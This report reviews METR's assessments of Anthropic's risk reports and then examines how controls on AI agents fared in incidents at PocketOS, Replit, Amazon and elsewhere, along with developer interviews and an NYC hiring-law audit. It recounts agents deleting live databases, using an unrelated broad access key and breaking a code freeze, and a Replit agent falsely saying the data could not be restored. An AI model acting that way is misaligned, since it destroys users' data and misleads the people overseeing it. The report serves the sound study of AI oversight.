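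*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

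The reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict itself. If a new bank employee has stolen nothing because he doesn't yet know how to open the safe, his manager can be fairly calm this month but shouldn't count on the same explanation after he has finished his training. Anthropic's business is to build more capable models, so a safety case that rests on limited capability weakens each time the company succeeds. A safety case that rested on tested monitoring might last longer.

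Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell because they had read the internal version of the risk report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Even a careful reader of the public version would have thought better of the monitoring. This is the clearest available demonstration that access can change an assessor's judgement, and it also shows that a company's choice of which examples to publish can make its controls look stronger than they are.

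Their access was otherwise narrow. They worked only from the internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. It sent comments, and METR made minor changes and kept all its conclusions.

Anthropic responded more fully by changing the terms for later reviews, although it announced this change five days before the October review appeared. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto what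 they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results under broader access came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers a different danger, that AI systems speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, the level at which Anthropic intends to take more care. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous report.

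On the same day, METR published a longer assessment of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred, and describe in general terms what kind of evidence was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading, and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure how to put it together.

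The November team saw far more than the October reviewers did, but it had to ask readers to take the best of that evidence on trust, whereas the October reviewers could publish everything they wrote. Wider access probably improved METR's judgement without making that judgement easier for anyone else to check.

METR had also judged a conclusion separately from its evidence in an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since,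 including its own tests of the model. The assessment of the evidence is the more useful half of all these reviews, and quoting only "METR agreed that the risk was low" leaves it out.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's own conditions for an evaluator are expertise and independence, and independence includes holding no equity in the company under review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. Gyges wrote in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

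Some of Gyges's evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its office is in a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. METR takes no cash from AI developers for its work but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suggests that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits this is a guess.

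Rules for financial auditors exist because ties like these can unintentionally soften a judgement. Yet METR publicly called the evidence inadequate in May, when it had strong social reasons to be gentle, and again in October, when Anthropic could have stopped publication. This record is decent evidence that METR does not just say what Anthropic wants. It is limited because outsiders cannot see whether friendliness led METR to leave out other criticisms.

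Gyges's complaints about size and power are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people with company laptops can examine a few important questions well, but they can't watch everything. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor, whereas METR can publish but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Even Anthropic's internal overseers have used their powers sparingly. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary, points out that the trust that helps choose the company's directors could have requested an outside review of the August report and had not.

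Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Of these, repeatability would help most with the doubts about METR. If METR wrote down how it had tested Anthropic's monitoring, and a second team with no ties to either organisation ran the same tests and got similar results, connections such as shared offices would matter much less to readers.

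## How have controls on agents performed in use?

Most public evidence about controls on agents in use comes from incidents in which a control failed. An incident can show which of the five claims about a control was false (that someone listed it, put it in place, designed it well, kept it operating or reduced harm with it), but not how often controls fail. Developers have also described their controls in interviews, and state auditors have checked how New York City enforces a law on hiring software.

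### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database with one request to Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best documented of the recent incidents because PocketOS and Railway both published accounts.

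PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an AI agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

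In its later explanation, which Crane calls a confession, the agent cited a written rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so on a strict reading the rule didn't cover deleting a storage volume. The rule was poorly designed to prevent this harm, even if the agent also ignored its intent. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event.

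PocketOS also believed its key had narrow powers. It had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key could do anything in the company's Railway account. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower keys. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower keys existed but concedes that customers could not easily tell which one to choose. Either way, PocketOS had not put least privilege in place. It could have discovered this by using the key to create and delete an empty volume.

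Railway had its own control, a 48-hour delay during which a customer could undo a deletion. The delay applied to deletions made on Railway's website, but deletions requested by other programs took effect at once. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes the agent's route as an older one without the safety check found in newer tools. The delay was flawed in design because, even if it worked perfectly on the website, it didn't cover a route that agents commonly use.

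The volume's backups seemed to have disappeared with it, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which also keeps off-site disaster backups, had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But 30 hours after the deletion, it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Rehearsing a recovery might have given him an answer sooner.

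Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to backups, and plans to make each key's powers clearer. The delay is a good fix, but it limits the damage, not the access. An agent with a broad key can still order a deletion, and somebody has to notice within two days. Abdelwahab also overstates the safety of Railway's newer connection for AI tools, writing that an agent can't "go rogue" through it because it offers only predefined actions. Predefined actions can still do harm. For example, the refund agent has only three predefined tools, and one of them pays out money.

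### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit that builds software from plain-language requests. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

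The freeze was on the list, but apparently nothing outside the agent enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures suggest that software had not been blocking changes during a freeze.

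Replit's documentation now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. This is a much stronger control than a freeze because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. A planning mode needs more scrutiny. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in its Plan Mode, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop. Crane had reason to be angry with Cursor, but the example shows why the bank should test a restricted mode by asking the agent to do something forbidden.

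Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

### Amazon, December 2025

The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an AWS outage the previous December. Amazon disputes this account. It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes that setting, and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. GeekWire says the newspaper reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS event entirely false.

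The control failed at implementation, because Amazon thought it had limited what the engineer's role could do but hadn't. This holds even if Amazon is right about the cause when it argues that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool, or with none.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's view may not represent the whole company, and reviewing code differs somewhat from reviewing access, but the remark is a reason to measure what the reviewers catch.

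In Nolan's main case, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live database, which held years of course data. Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but Grigorev had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He later wrote that this had removed the safety checks. Anthropic could truthfully list human approval among the product's controls even though Grigorev was not using it.

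Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS, so the owners in all three database deletions got their data back. Backups and delays seem to have been more dependable than instructions. This helps the bank less, because it can't restore a refund from a backup once the fraudster has spent the money.

### What developers say about their controls

For *The Perils of Agency* (June 2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about how they choose controls and whether they can tell if the controls work. Each interview lasted about an hour. Seven of the developers worked on customer support, and at least one worked on an agent that handled bank transactions. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product. They then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the controls on each.

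Ten developers had trouble assessing risks, often because they lacked ground truth, meaning reliable examples of right and wrong behaviour to test the agent against. One developer building a legal and compliance agent said there was almost no way to call an answer correct or incorrect. Another couldn't get enough examples from a client's specialised work. Without such examples, a team can't measure how many errors a control catches, or whether a new control catches more.

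A small test set also makes it hard to enforce a minimum score. One developer considered an agent that scored below 80% to be actively harmful. If an agent passes 40 of 50 test cases, it scores exactly 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the team can't tell whether the agent's true pass rate is well above 80% or well below it.

The developers described a wide range of controls, and the next table lists six of the most relevant.

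| Control | Developers who described it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, actions or response formats | 15 | The agent adapts less well to unusual requests |
| Validation of the agent's work, often by another model | 14 | The validator can also make mistakes |
| Filters on data going in or out | 11 | Some filters run on language models |
| Limits on the data and tools the agent can reach | 9 | A limit written only as an instruction may not hold |
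| Narrower tools and a simpler environment | 8 | The agent can do less |
| Confirmation or approval by a person | 7 | The agent works less independently |

Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, because many of the controls ran on the same kind of model as the agent. One team had built a second agent to check whether the first agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended. The developer conceded that the second agent had too little knowledge of the subject and couldn't always determine whether the two matched.

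Another developer called such a checker "another point of failure". The harm its mistakes do depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can only block refunds, its mistakes delay honest customers but can't send money to a fraudster, so the bank could reasonably accept a rather unreliable checker. The bank should not let the same checker approve refunds that an employee would otherwise review, because its mistakes would then cost the bank money.

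Several controls worked by making the product less of an agent, which Lee and colleagues see as the central difficulty. One team replaced its agent's free choice of steps with a fixed workflow. Another developer complained that an agent becomes less valuable as the team limits its tools. In the refund agent's case, the bank loses little by using a fixed rule to decide whether $900 needs approval, because leaving that decision to a model has little benefit.

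Workload and responsibility also affected what the developers did. Twenty-two said that controls added engineering work, and 15 described risks for which they thought someone else was partly responsible, such as the team that had built a tool the agent used. One admitted that relying on a disclaimer was "just giving up".

Each figure is the number of developers who raised a theme in conversation. Ten described trouble with assessment, but the other 25 may also have lacked good test data. All 35 worked for one company, as did the three people who coded the transcripts. The developers had experience reducing risks in agents, so they were probably more aware of the problems than most. Lee and colleagues recorded what developers said about their controls but did not test the controls.

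Claims about whole industries rest on weaker evidence. Carter and Ellison's report on older risk frameworks and agents draws partly on a half-day, invitation-only summit in London with about 50 technology executives and other specialists. FINOS hosted the summit, and the report recommends moving more of this work to forums such as FINOS. The executives may well be right to worry, but a meeting can't show how many firms have unenforced written policies.

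### New York City's hiring law

For New York City's Local Law 144, unlike for the incidents, there are two reviews of the same companies' paperwork. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. It wasn't written for agents, but it is a useful test of compliance on paper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

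DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties for employers that use a tool covered by the law: they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

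None of those duties sets a minimum ratio, so an employer could fulfil all three while publishing a ratio of 0.3. *Null Compliance* (2024) adds that the audits measure only this type of bias, and only for race and gender. Even full compliance would therefore not show that a tool treats applicants fairly.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. City staff had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication.

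The Comptroller called the 17 potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city's reviewers caught about 6% of them. If only nine were real, including that one, they caught about 11%. This comparison is still better evidence about a control than any of the incidents, because two teams examined the same material and nobody chose the companies for having failed.

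The sample has a different bias because it excluded the plainest violators, employers that used a hiring tool and published no audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified employers with published audits.

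The city had better procedures available, but its reviewers didn't use its formal enforcement workbook or consult its technology office. Of the five claims, the one that failed here was therefore operation.

Complaints were the city's main way of finding violations, and that control failed too. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to report problems with hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Relying on complaints was also doubtful from the start, because a rejected applicant usually can't see whether an auditor used the wrong data.

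In its reply, the city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The low number of complaints is weak evidence for that view, because most test calls were misrouted. The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. DLA Piper, which sells legal advice to employers, expects stricter enforcement. That may happen, but the city has rejected some of the steps most likely to uncover violations.

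### What stays out of the record

Crane and Lemkin posted publicly about their incidents, journalists reported on the posts, and incident databases then added the articles. An entry in a database may therefore be a copy of a press report rather than a separate investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) and *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) both reproduce news stories. The second contains a minor error. It dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday, and Crane's account points to the 24th.

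Controls rarely make the news when they work. If Railway's delay had applied to the agent's request, PocketOS could have undone the deletion that afternoon, and few people outside the company would have heard about it.

Comparing controls by counting their public failures is risky, because the count also depends on how many companies use each control. Suppose 10,000 companies rely on written instructions to protect their databases, and 1% of them lose data in a year. Another 500 use a badly configured technical block, and 4% of them lose data. Newspapers could report 100 failures of instructions and only 20 of the block, although each company with the block was four times as likely to lose data.

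Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it benefits if the number alarms people. Even if the count is accurate, we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many agents were in use. The rate would be almost 2% if the cases came from 10,000 agents and about 0.002% if they came from 10 million.

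Failures can also stay hidden. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the December disruption, and the public learned of Kiro's alleged role only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Nolan describes a dispute over whether AI contributed to later outages at Amazon's shopping website. An internal document first cited AI-assisted changes as a factor, and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. A researcher who had only the final document would not know that it had once cited AI. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

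The public record probably overrepresents deletions relative to small errors of judgement, because a missing database stops a business within minutes, while an unjustified $480 refund looks like any other refund. The bank is more likely to face the small errors.

Thieves used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool to steal $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026). Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, later suggested that the company had given its AI tools too much access. But InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported in late November that Binance had still not established the technical cause, so it is too early to say which control failed, despite the size of the loss.

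Organisations could correct some of this bias by recording what their controls stop. The bank, for example, could count the unjustified refunds that its employees reject. Railway could publish how many deletions its customers undo within 48 hours, and how many of those an agent had requested.
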